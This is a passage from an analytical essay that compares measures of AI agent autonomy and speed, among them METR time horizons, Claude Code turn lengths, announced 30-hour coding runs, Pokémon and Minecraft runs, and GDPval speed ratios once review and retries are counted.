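*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed 200,000 of the company's internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. It measured the longest chain of tool calls in each transcript without human input. Between the two months, the average chain grew from 9.8 calls to 21.2, while human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1 and the estimated difficulty of the tasks rose. Employees seem to have been sending fewer and larger requests.

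Anthropic summarizes these results as showing that Claude Code now generally handles around 20 actions before it needs a person. That overstates the finding, because 21.2 is the average length of the longest chains, and most chains will be shorter. More than half of the engineers and researchers in the accompanying survey also said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. People can still do a lot of checking after a long chain of actions.

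Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extended the counting to ordinary users, covering about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Some of the better evidence that action counts reflect autonomy is that they varied with who made the decisions. When the user made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, Claude took about eight actions per prompt. When Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do, it took about 16.

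Turn lengths also vary with the user's expertise. Prompts from users Claude rated as novices at the task led to about five actions, and those from experts to about 12. Part of that difference comes from the kind of work experts bring. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step on its five-level scale of expertise. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

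Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked beyond Anthropic's products in *Measuring Agents in Production*. From July to October 2025, they asked people who build agents how many steps their systems take before a human intervenes. They received 60 answers about systems in use or in a pilot phase. Of these systems, 68% took at most 10 steps and 47% took fewer than five. The sample is small and probably over-represents the researchers' professional networks.

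Developers keep these numbers low largely on purpose. In interviews, teams told Pan and colleagues that they restricted their agents to keep them reliable, and 16 of the 20 systems studied in depth followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. The count therefore reflects what developers allow, which fits Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy as a design decision, but it is a poor measure of what the underlying models could do.

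The number 10 keeps turning up in these studies, but it means something different each time:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, February 2025 | Longest chain of tool calls in each transcript, averaged | 9.8 |
| Anthropic's users, October 2025 to April 2026 | Actions per prompt, averaged | About 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool calls per request | Average 10.8, median 2 |
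| Pan and colleagues | Steps a system takes before a human intervenes | At most 10 in 68% of systems |

The first three figures describe transcripts, prompts or requests, so heavy users count for more. In the survey, each system counts once, however many people it serves. You can't tell from this table whether Anthropic staff in early 2025 gave their agents more or less freedom than the surveyed companies did.

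A count of actions also doesn't measure how large each action is. Reading one file counts as one tool call, and so does running a test suite for eight minutes. An agent that has to rename something in 200 files can edit them one at a time or write a short script and run it once.

Coding agents can work through the same task very differently. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) gave three of them the same visual reasoning tasks to solve by writing a program. Codex made a median of 3 tool calls before it started writing, Claude Code 7 and Google's Gemini CLI 19. Gemini CLI kept measuring pixels and adjusting its program throughout the session, while Codex usually wrote the whole program in nearly a single pass. Neither approach is more autonomous. Failures can also raise the number of tool calls, as Gemma's loop of failed file edits did.

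Tool calls can be misleading even when they are used only for sampling. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on its public interface, but it warns that this method over-represents agents that make many calls in a row, as coding agents do. The share of agents that do software engineering could therefore be well under half.

### Five hours of human work, 42 minutes of run time

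To compare METR's five hours with Anthropic's 42 minutes, you need the agent's speed ratio. The break-even speed ratio is the one at which the two figures describe the same amount of work:

break-even speed ratio = time horizon / turn length = 300 minutes / 42 minutes ≈ 7

If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it does about five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the gap disappears. The table shows the results for other speeds.

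| Speed ratio | Human time for the work in a 42-minute turn | Agent's run time on a five-hour task | Horizon divided by the turn's human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 minutes | 5 hours | 7.1 |
| 3 | 2 hours 6 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2.4 |
| 7 | 4 hours 54 minutes | 43 minutes | 1.0 |
| 20 | 14 hours | 15 minutes | 0.4 |

Treating the two figures as the same unit assumes a speed ratio of 1 and gives a sevenfold gap. At a ratio of 3, the gap shrinks to about a third of that. At 20, the gap reverses, and the longest turns would contain nearly three times as much work as a task at the agent's horizon.

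The break-even ratio is uncertain because it depends on the estimated time horizon. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, which gives break-even ratios from 4 to 17 for a 42-minute turn.

Anthropic's turn length also covers all interactive use of Claude Code, not just use with Opus 4.5. Jellyfish reports turn lengths by model, so Opus 4.6's horizon can be paired with its own turn length. Its horizon of about 12 hours, divided by its 99.9th percentile turn length of 70 to 100 minutes, gives a break-even ratio between 7 and 10. The horizon had more than doubled since Opus 4.5, but the break-even ratio was only slightly higher.

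Agents can work that fast on some tasks. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said their agents outperformed people tenfold even when the agents took minutes to respond. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, and Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days of work. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast.

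But these are successes that people chose to talk about, and the longest turns probably get less done per minute than average. Suppose a 42-minute turn consists of 12 minutes of work at nine times human speed and 30 minutes of waiting for tests. The work would take a person 108 minutes, so the ratio for the whole turn is only 2.6, not counting any time the person would also spend waiting. Applying a ninefold ratio from short, busy runs to the whole turn would put the human work at more than six hours.

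### A percentile of use and a rate of success

Even an accurate speed ratio wouldn't make the comparison fair, because METR's 50% is a success rate, while Anthropic's 99.9% is the share of turns shorter than a given length. Those turns include ones that failed, got stuck or were interrupted.

Neither number is the obvious one to pick. A user might reasonably refuse to hand over a task that the agent will fail half the time, and want 80% instead. By the rule of thumb from METR's early results, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 75 minutes here. On the other side, you could look at the median turn instead of the longest ones. The break-even speed ratio changes enormously:

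| | 50% horizon (5 hours) | 80% horizon (about 75 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile turn (42 minutes) | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Median turn (45 seconds) | 400 | 100 |

The gap disappears if an agent is about twice as fast as a person when the longest turns are compared with the 80% horizon, but the agent would have to be 400 times as fast when the median turn is compared with the 50% horizon. Depending on which figures are chosen, the comparison can support either the claim that people underuse agents or the claim that they don't.

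The percentile also changes when new people start using the product. Suppose Claude Code's users make a million turns a week, of which 1,000 last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users add a million short turns while the old users carry on as before, the 1,000 long turns become one in 2,000 and the 99.9th percentile falls. In Jellyfish's data, the turn at the 99.9th percentile is about 3.5 times as long as the one at the 99th. If Anthropic's long turns are distributed in the same way, the figure would drop from 45 minutes to about 31. The actual fall after mid-January was smaller, so the new users probably made some long turns too.

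Claude Code's turn lengths depend on who uses it and what they ask for, whereas METR measures its time horizon on its own set of tasks. If people mostly want quick answers and small edits from a coding agent, most turns will be short however capable the agent becomes.

### A turn and a task

In METR's tests, the agent gets the instructions once and works without human help until it finishes or runs out of its allowance. In Claude Code, a task often takes several turns. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's June report.

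Suppose an agent that works seven times as fast as a person takes on a five-hour task, which needs about 43 minutes of run time. After seven minutes, it asks which of two designs the user prefers. Later it needs a password, and then the user corrects a misunderstanding. With other interruptions like these, the work takes six turns of about seven minutes each. The agent has completed a task at its time horizon with some help, but its longest recorded turn is about seven minutes, so a chart of the 99.9th percentile of turn lengths would show nothing unusual.

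This is a real difference in autonomy, because the agent relied on a person five times. But it doesn't show how much the agent could have done without that help. The agent might have failed without the password but managed well without the design advice.

A long turn can also consist of several short tasks. A user might paste in ten unrelated bugs, each of which would take an engineer half an hour, and have the agent fix them all in one 43-minute turn. At the same speed ratio, this also comes to five hours of human work. By METR's standard, though, the agent has done ten half-hour tasks, and an agent with a time horizon far below five hours could complete most of them. So even if we knew exactly how much human work each turn represented, we couldn't tell from the total how difficult the work was.

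### Anthropic's own comparison

Anthropic says Claude Code turn lengths aren't directly comparable with METR's five-hour figure, because METR tests what a model can do in an idealised setting, with no human interaction or real-world consequences, while in Claude Code the agent pauses for feedback and users interrupt. It also says METR's figure measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that run time depends on things like the speed of the model and the user's computer, and that it doesn't try to reason across the two metrics. It mentions METR's figure because readers who know it may wonder why the turn lengths are so much lower.

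In the main text, Anthropic goes further than in the footnote, saying that capability evaluations and turn lengths together suggest a "deployment overhang", in which people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It's hard to see how the two metrics can support this together if neither can be used to draw conclusions about the other.

Anthropic had explained this distinction but blurred it a few months later, when it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that METR had found Claude Mythos Preview could "work for" at least 16 hours. Jellyfish Research makes the same mistake more explicitly, using METR's doubling time to predict that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

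Anthropic has other evidence for an overhang. The smooth rise in the longest turns suggests that people let the agent run for longer even when there was no new model. If so, they had probably been giving it less freedom than it could handle. This is suggestive, although the product and its users were constantly changing. Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both findings compare Claude Code with itself over time, so they don't need a speed ratio, but neither shows how large the overhang is.

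## Long runs: a 30-hour coding session and a 400-hour Pokémon game

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, it reported that the model had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR put the same model's time horizon at about two hours. If these figures measured the same thing, they would imply that someone had used the agent for work 15 times as long as it could handle. The Claude Code data gave the opposite impression, that people used agents for only a seventh of what they could do.

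### What the developers disclosed

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* mentions the run in one sentence. It doesn't specify the task, the result, how long the agent was idle, whether anyone helped it, or how many other runs failed. *Anthropic says its new AI model "maintained focus" for 30 hours* (Edwards, 2025), published on the day of the release, pointed out the lack of detail.

Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that the agent had built an entire software application with "minimal oversight", which implies some oversight. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, summarizing a report in The Verge, describes a chat program similar to Slack or Teams and says the agent stopped when it had finished. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic Says Its AI Can Clone Enterprise Apps Like Slack*, describe a test in which Claude built a workplace chat app,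 presumably the same one.

The agent could have written its 11,000 lines of code in 39 minutes, assuming about ten tokens per line (110,000 tokens in total) and the 47 tokens per second that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude. It must have spent the other 29 hours reasoning, testing, rewriting code, waiting for tools or repeating work without making progress. The announcement gives no breakdown, so you can't tell how much of that time was useful.

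The announcement also quotes a customer who says the model "handles 30+ hours of autonomous coding". Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours*, identifies him as Sean Ward, the chief executive of iGent AI. His quote doesn't describe any particular project.

OpenAI had made a similar claim two weeks earlier in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). It reported that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, had worked independently for more than seven hours at a time on large, complex tasks. OpenAI did describe the outcome, though only in general terms, saying that the agent fixed its own test failures and eventually delivered a successful implementation. The same page gives an example of a large task, a change to 232 files in the open-source project Gitea. But that example comes from a separate evaluation, and OpenAI doesn't connect it with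 the seven-hour runs.

In November, OpenAI raised the figure to more than 24 hours in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). These runs came from internal evaluations, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI shared no details of the work. The announcement includes a video of the agent reorganising the code of one of OpenAI's programs, but OpenAI trimmed it and sped it up. The announcement also advises developers to review the agent's work before using it, so the job may take more human time after the run ends.

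Replit (2025) advertises that its coding agent, Agent 3, can work by itself for "up to 200 minutes", which is what the product allows, not the length of a particular run. According to Marketing AI Institute, Replit bases its claim that Agent 3 is "10X more autonomous" on run time, since the previous version could run for about 20 minutes. By that reasoning, an agent that did the same work twice as fast would be half as autonomous. Some of the extra time presumably goes to a new feature, in which the agent tests its app in a real browser and fixes the problems it finds, which may well produce better apps but doesn't make the agent ten times as autonomous.

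### The runs beside METR's horizons

METR's January tables have no estimate for Replit's agent or GPT-5-Codex, so the table below uses GPT-5's estimate for GPT-5-Codex. It also includes Claude Opus 4, which Fortune says could run for seven hours. All the time horizons come from METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | Announced run | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Run divided by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
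| Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | 86 minutes (44 to 144) | 4.9 |
| GPT-5-Codex | Over 7 hours | 138 minutes (68 to 281), for GPT-5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | 122 minutes (59 to 252) | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | 173 minutes (81 to 411) | 8.3 |

Uncertainty in the horizons can't explain ratios this large. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The estimate for Sonnet 4.5 also rose from 122 minutes to 164 when METR ran it on the same tasks with newer testing software. But even at 252 minutes, the top of the interval in the table, the 30-hour run would be seven times as long as the horizon.

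The two measures also rank the models differently. Sonnet 4.5 has the longest run but only the third-longest horizon, although the differences between the horizons are small compared with their error bars.

Announced run lengths also grew much faster than horizons. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) calls the increase from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 "a big step up". The longest run became 4.3 times as long in four months, while the horizon became 1.4 times as long. A record run depends on somebody giving the agent a big enough job and leaving it alone, so Anthropic may have tried harder to get a long run with Sonnet 4.5.

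### How a two-hour horizon allows a 30-hour run

To compare the agent's 30 hours with a horizon in human hours, you need to know how long a skilled person would take to build the chat program. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include an estimate. At a fifteenth of human speed, the agent would have done two hours of human work in its 30 hours, which matches its horizon. At four times human speed, it would have done 120 hours, or three working weeks.

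So correcting the units could eliminate the gap or make it four times as large. A person is unlikely to write an 11,000-line chat program in two hours, so if the program works, the agent probably completed a task well above its horizon.

This would still be compatible with METR's estimate, because agents sometimes succeed on tasks longer than their horizon. With the slope from the earlier worked example (β = 0.7) and a horizon of 122 minutes, the curve gives these predictions:

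| Human-expert duration | Predicted success | Chance of at least one success in 20 different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 30 hours | 6.2% | 72% |
| 120 hours | 1.6% | 28% |

The last column treats the 20 results as independent. These predictions are rough because METR had very few tasks this long. But they show how a company that tries many long jobs can expect a success to announce, even if the agent usually fails. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so the run could have been one of two or one of 50.

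The chat program may also be easier for an agent than its length suggests. A developer can build and test its parts, such as accounts, channels and search, almost separately, and the model has probably seen the code of many similar programs. METR tries to exclude tasks that split into independent pieces. It also scores every attempt, whereas "an entire application" could mean anything from a polished product to an unreliable demo.

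### 813 hours of Pokémon, then 406

Unlike the tasks in the coding announcements, Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game for the Game Boy, has a known human completion time. The player catches and trains creatures, defeats eight gym leaders and then beats the champion of the Pokémon League.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two complete Pokémon runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, started streaming the first on 28 March 2025, and the agent won on 2 May after 813 hours. There are 840 hours in those 35 days, so the agent played almost round the clock.

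During that run, Zhang changed the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to the game, whenever difficulties came up. In a cave near the end, for instance, the agent solved two of four boulder-pushing puzzles and then made slow progress on the others, so Zhang gave it a special tool for them. He started a second run on 22 May with a later version of the model and made no changes to the harness. This time the agent finished in 406.5 hours, or about 17 days.

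People finish the game much faster. Game Rant gives 26 hours for the main story, citing HowLongToBeat, a site that collects completion times from players. RAWG's *Pokémon Red, Blue, Yellow* lists an average playtime of 33 hours, though this may include people who never finished or who kept playing after the end.

| | Run time | Speed ratio, if people take 26 hours | Speed ratio, if people take 33 hours |
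|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 813 hours | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Second run | 406.5 hours | 0.064 | 0.081 |

Based on the 26-hour figure, the agent took 31 times as long as a typical player in the first run and 16 times as long in the second. These ratios would be even higher if the players had worked as fast as they could, as METR's contractors do, because most people who play Pokémon are in no hurry.

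At the second run's ratio, Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours would equal 1 hour 55 minutes of human work, just under the model's horizon. That estimate is unrealistically low for the chat program, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the programming tasks they complete, but it shows that a 30-hour run could contain only about two hours of human work.

The shorter Pokémon run was better, because the second agent did the same job with less help in half the time. It even went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional area that is probably the hardest in the game.

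### Why the agent was so slow

Gemini struggled to read the Game Boy's screen, so Zhang's harness extracted game information from the console's memory and gave it to the model as text. When he removed the images for part of the game, the agent played about as well as before. Other models seem to have had trouble with screens too, since METR measured much shorter horizons for visual computer use.

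The agent also did a lot of reasoning for each stretch of play. To cross a maze, it called a second copy of Gemini, which often worked through more than 100,000 tokens of context to find a path of up to 50 moves. Every 25 turns, another copy checked the agent's play for mistakes. A faster model didn't necessarily help. Gemini 2.5 Flash took much less time per action but needed more actions to make progress.

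Gemini spent some of the time acting on false beliefs. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, he wants tea instead. Gemini evidently mixed up the versions and spent "many, many hours" looking for tea that doesn't exist in the original. Telling the model to play as if it had never seen the game seems to have reduced mistakes like this in the second run.

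The agent also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, although Google calls this observation anecdotal. The harness kept the agent's history short by summarising it every 100 turns and compressing the summaries every 1,000.

The harness caused one of the delays. On a sloping road where the game keeps pushing the player south, the agent got stuck on a spot that a person could leave by pressing the buttons quickly, which the harness didn't allow. After four hours of failed attempts, the agent thought of using a move that flies the player to another town.

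The agent could also be excessively persistent. In a separate run, it lost to the second gym leader, Misty, and won the rematch after spending more than 24 hours training two Pokémon. A typical player finishes the whole game in about that time.

### What later models have done

Newer models can play the opening of the game from the screen. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) measured how many frames of game time they took to reach the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or roughly 11 minutes at the Game Boy's 60 frames per second.

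| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time | Multiple of the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 11.8 |

These multiples aren't directly comparable with Gemini's 16. The first badge is only a small part of the game, the comparison is with the world record holder instead of a typical player, and game time may differ from the agent's run time. Still, these agents came closer to the record holder's time than Gemini did to a typical player's.

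In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes to defeat the dragon at the end of the game, while the median human player takes 45 hours. The speed ratio is 1.65 for the team, or 0.41 if you add up the four agents' time. The agents played on Easy and acted by writing programs instead of using a keyboard, so their task wasn't quite the same as a person's.

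This run is much better documented than those in the coding announcements. The agents wrote and ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times, and six server restarts paused the world for about 20 minutes in total. A day in Minecraft lasts 20 minutes, so the 81 days that passed in the game equal 27 hours, which shows that the game kept running while the agents were thinking.

### The best case for counting hours

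A long run can be evidence that an agent stays coherent, meaning that it keeps pursuing the same goal and remembers enough of its work to make progress. Edwards notes that earlier agents typically lost coherence over long periods. One reason is that a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shortens its history whenever the window is nearly full, keeping what matters most, and continues. OpenAI calls this compaction and says it lets the model complete tasks that would previously have failed.

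A successful long run is also evidence that an agent can recover from errors. If each of the 2,783 Minecraft programs had carried a 1% chance of ruining the whole attempt, the agents would have had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the end (0.99^2783). For even odds of finishing, the risk per program would have to be about one in 4,000. The agents died 605 times, so they clearly made mistakes far more often than that and must have recovered from nearly all of them.

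A long run is more impressive when the task is less forgiving. Minecraft and Pokémon both let a player carry on after a defeat, so a bad decision usually delays progress rather than ending the game. Programming can be forgiving too, if the agent has good tests and can go back to an earlier version of the code. An agent that ran a company's payroll for 30 hours would have fewer chances to undo a mistake.

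Google presents the Pokémon runs as evidence of long-term coherence, and I see no strong reason to doubt this, even though the agent was very slow. The agent had to connect steps that were far apart. To light up a dark cave, it had to catch ten kinds of Pokémon, go back to find a man who gives out the move Flash, catch a Pokémon that could learn Flash, and teach it the move. An agent that forgot its aim halfway through would have wandered around indefinitely.

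### What a long run has to come with

A run is evidence of coherence only if the developer chose the task beforehand and someone other than the agent checked the result. In a game, reaching the ending confirms the result. Independent testers could try the chat program, and the developer could publish its code. The developer also has to report every attempt, because a single success is much weaker evidence if 20 other runs failed.

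A report of a long run should also explain how the agent spent the time. A log that separates generation, tool use and waiting would show whether the agent worked for all 30 hours or spent 20 of them waiting for slow tests. Times for intermediate milestones, which both the Pokémon and the Minecraft reports include, show whether the agent was still making progress late in the run.

An agent can work for a long time without making progress, and sticking to a plan for that long can be a mistake. Fujinuma and colleagues gave models Opus 5's route to the first Pokémon badge and 200 rounds to shorten it. Every model ended at around 395% of the record, almost the same as the original route. In another game, five of six models finished a level about four to five times as fast when they started from scratch as when they tried to improve a slow route.

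Developers should also list the human help, including changes to the software around the model (the harness). By this standard, Gemini's second run is much stronger evidence than its first, although Zhang had already designed the harness to handle problems from the first run.

The run could be compared with a time horizon if someone estimated how long the task would take a person. Even a rough estimate of 100 hours for the chat program would rule out the possibility that the agent had spent 30 hours on work a person could do in two.

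The most informative test would be to repeat the job, but stop the agent every hour and hand the code and a page of notes to a fresh copy with no other memory of the work. If the copies do just as well, the job did not require 30 hours of continuous memory. If they do much worse, the original agent was using something it had learned earlier in the run that was not in the code or notes.

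## GDPval: how retries and review change the speed ratio

The companies that announced long runs gave the agent's time but not the time a person would need. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional office work, gives both. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as human experts, but the advantage fell to between 1.1 and 1.4 times when the comparison included the time an expert would spend checking the result and redoing the task if the result wasn't good enough.

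### The tasks and the judges

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own past work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by an expert. In an example on the conference poster for *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a PDF guide to taking reservations.

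OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and the timing analysis covers only those. Each model tried every task three times. Three experts from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the human expert's product, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the expert's or better.

All the speed figures are for OpenAI's models. Patwardhan and colleagues couldn't time Claude because they ran it through Anthropic's own interface, which doesn't show how long the model took, and they had a similar problem with Gemini and Grok.

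### From 90 times to 1.12 times

The analysis uses four numbers:

- H, the human time, averages 404 minutes. The experts who wrote the tasks reported it, and other experts checked it.
- M, the model's time, averages about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5. OpenAI took it from the response times of three runs per task.
- R, the review time, averages 109 minutes. This is how long experts took the first time they graded a task.
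- w, the success rate, is 39.0% for GPT-5.

The raw ratio is H / M = 404 / 4.5, or 90. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported it as "roughly a hundred times faster", but noted that this figure leaves out the human effort needed in a real workplace. The raw ratio also isn't a true speed ratio, because the work wasn't equally good. The judges preferred the expert's product about 60% of the time.

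Suppose an expert lets the model try once. The expert waits for the model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough, which happens with probability 1 − w:

time with one attempt = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives 1.12.

The expert could also keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. Call the expected time for this T. The first attempt costs M + R, and if it fails, the expert is back at the start with T still to go. So T = M + R + (1 − w) × T, which gives:

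time with repeated attempts = (M + R) / w

For GPT-5 this is 113.5 / 0.39 = 291 minutes, and the ratio is 1.39.

| Model | Success rate | Raw ratio | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The raw speed ratio ranks the models in the reverse order of how much time they would save an expert. GPT-4o is the fastest model, but an expert who used it would take longer than one who worked alone, and much longer if they kept retrying.

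One attempt saves time only if M + R is less than w × H, so the success rate w has to be above (M + R) / H, which is 28% for GPT-5. If the model's first attempt fails, the expert faces the same choice as before, so the threshold is the same and, by this reasoning, another attempt is worthwhile if the first one was.

Most of the fall from 90 to 1.39 comes from review. If you count GPT-5's failed runs but not review, each success takes 4.5 / 0.39 = 11.5 minutes of run time, a ratio of 35. Including review lowers the ratio by a factor of 25, to 1.39. The 35 is better for comparing run times with METR's time horizons, since neither includes human review time. For deciding whether to use the model, the ratios of 1.12 and 1.39 matter more.

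### How much the inputs matter

The review time is probably too high, because the graders compared at least two products and wrote detailed reasons for their choice, while someone who just wants to use the result has only one to read. Patwardhan and colleagues add that an expert would review later attempts faster and improve the request after each failure, neither of which is included in the formula.

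The success rate depends on how good the work has to be. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 products that had lost to the human version, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic and the rest acceptable or better than the human's. An expert who redid only the bad and catastrophic ones would redo about 18% of all tasks instead of 61%.

The human time is uncertain too. The timing analysis uses 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, but the paper's summary table gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks. Here is how each change would affect GPT-5's ratios:

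| Assumption | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| The model is instant | 1.14 | 1.45 |
| Success rate of 44% | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| Review takes half as long | 1.32 | 2.67 |
| Human time is 9.49 hours | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| Only bad or catastrophic work counts as failure | 2.18 | 2.93 |

Raising GPT-5's success rate by five percentage points would improve the speed ratio for repeated attempts more than making the model infinitely fast. Patwardhan and colleagues achieved a gain of that size by telling the model to check its work and formatting more carefully. Even if the extra checks doubled the run time, the ratio would be 1.51.

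Some other simplifications make the model look better than it is. The analysis doesn't count the time spent writing the request, and GDPval's requests are detailed. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The analysis also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses to human experts involved such mistakes.

The formula also underestimates the time spent redoing failed work, because it uses averages and models succeed less often on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks take two hours and the model succeeds on 50% of them, and the other half take 12 hours and it succeeds on 30%. The averages are seven hours and 40%, so the formula predicts an average of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 hours of redone work per task. The actual average is (0.5 × 2 + 0.7 × 12) / 2 = 4.7 hours.

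### Newer models take longer and save more time

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons and worked at more than 11 times their speed. If the experts still take 404 minutes per task, GPT-5.2 took up to 37 minutes, or up to about eight times as long as GPT-5.

OpenAI didn't publish ratios that include review for this model, but the same formulas give 1.53 for one attempt and 1.97 for repeated attempts. So the time saved went up even though the raw speed advantage fell from 90 to about 11.

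Counting ties as wins makes a large difference to the ratios. GPT-5.2 clearly won only 49.8% of comparisons, which would give ratios of 1.16 and 1.38. The 39.0% in the original analysis probably includes ties, because OpenAI later gave GPT-5 38.8% for wins and ties and 35.5% for clear wins. On clear wins alone, GPT-5's ratios would be 1.08 and 1.26, so GPT-5.2 is ahead whether or not ties count.

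OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model wins or ties 83.0% of the time. If its run time were the same as GPT-5.2's, the speed ratios would be 1.88 and 2.30. As long as review takes 109 minutes, even an instant model that never failed would be only 404 / 109 = 3.7 times as fast as an expert working alone.

### Retries on longer tasks

Retries are much cheaper when a program can check the result, as in METR's tasks. The number of retries then depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposes a simple model in which the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-expert duration. The success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

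success rate = 2^(−H / h)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. A task twice as long as the horizon requires the agent to complete two stretches of length h, so it succeeds 25% of the time. Ord explains this by describing a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task.

The expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate, or 2^(H / h). That is 2 for a task at the horizon and 8 for a task three times as long. Longer tasks also make each attempt longer. If the agent works s times as fast as a person:

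expected run time = (H / s) × 2^(H / h)

The table shows an agent that has a two-hour horizon and works nine times as fast as a person, with a checker that takes no time.

| Human-expert duration | Success rate | Expected attempts | Run time per attempt | Expected total run time | Speed ratio with failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 1.4 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | 6.4 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 2 | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | 4.5 |
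| 4 hours | 25% | 4 | 27 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes | 2.3 |
| 6 hours | 12.5% | 8 | 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1.1 |
| 10 hours | 3.1% | 32 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 35 hours 33 minutes | 0.3 |

Going from a two-hour task to a six-hour one triples the human time but multiplies the agent's run time by 12. A usage log for the six-hour task would show over five hours of agent work. Every attempt ran nine times as fast as a human, but someone who saw only the total might conclude that the agent works at about human speed.

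A faster agent doesn't extend this range by much. The agent takes as long as a person when H = h × log₂(s), which is 6.3 hours here. Doubling the agent's speed adds only two hours to this figure, while doubling its horizon raises the figure to 12.7 hours. *Agent economics* (2026) applies the same model to the case for investing more than $2 trillion in AI infrastructure.

Checking the work in stages helps much more. Suppose a reviewer splits the six-hour task into three two-hour stages and can check each one before the next begins. Each stage needs an average of two attempts of about 13 minutes each, so the whole task takes 80 minutes instead of 320. After a failure, the agent repeats only one stage instead of the whole task. This only works if the reviewer can tell at the end of a stage whether the work is right so far, which is often hard when a design mistake only causes trouble later.

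### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that it is between a sixth and a quarter. The success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

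success rate = 2^(−(H / h)^k)

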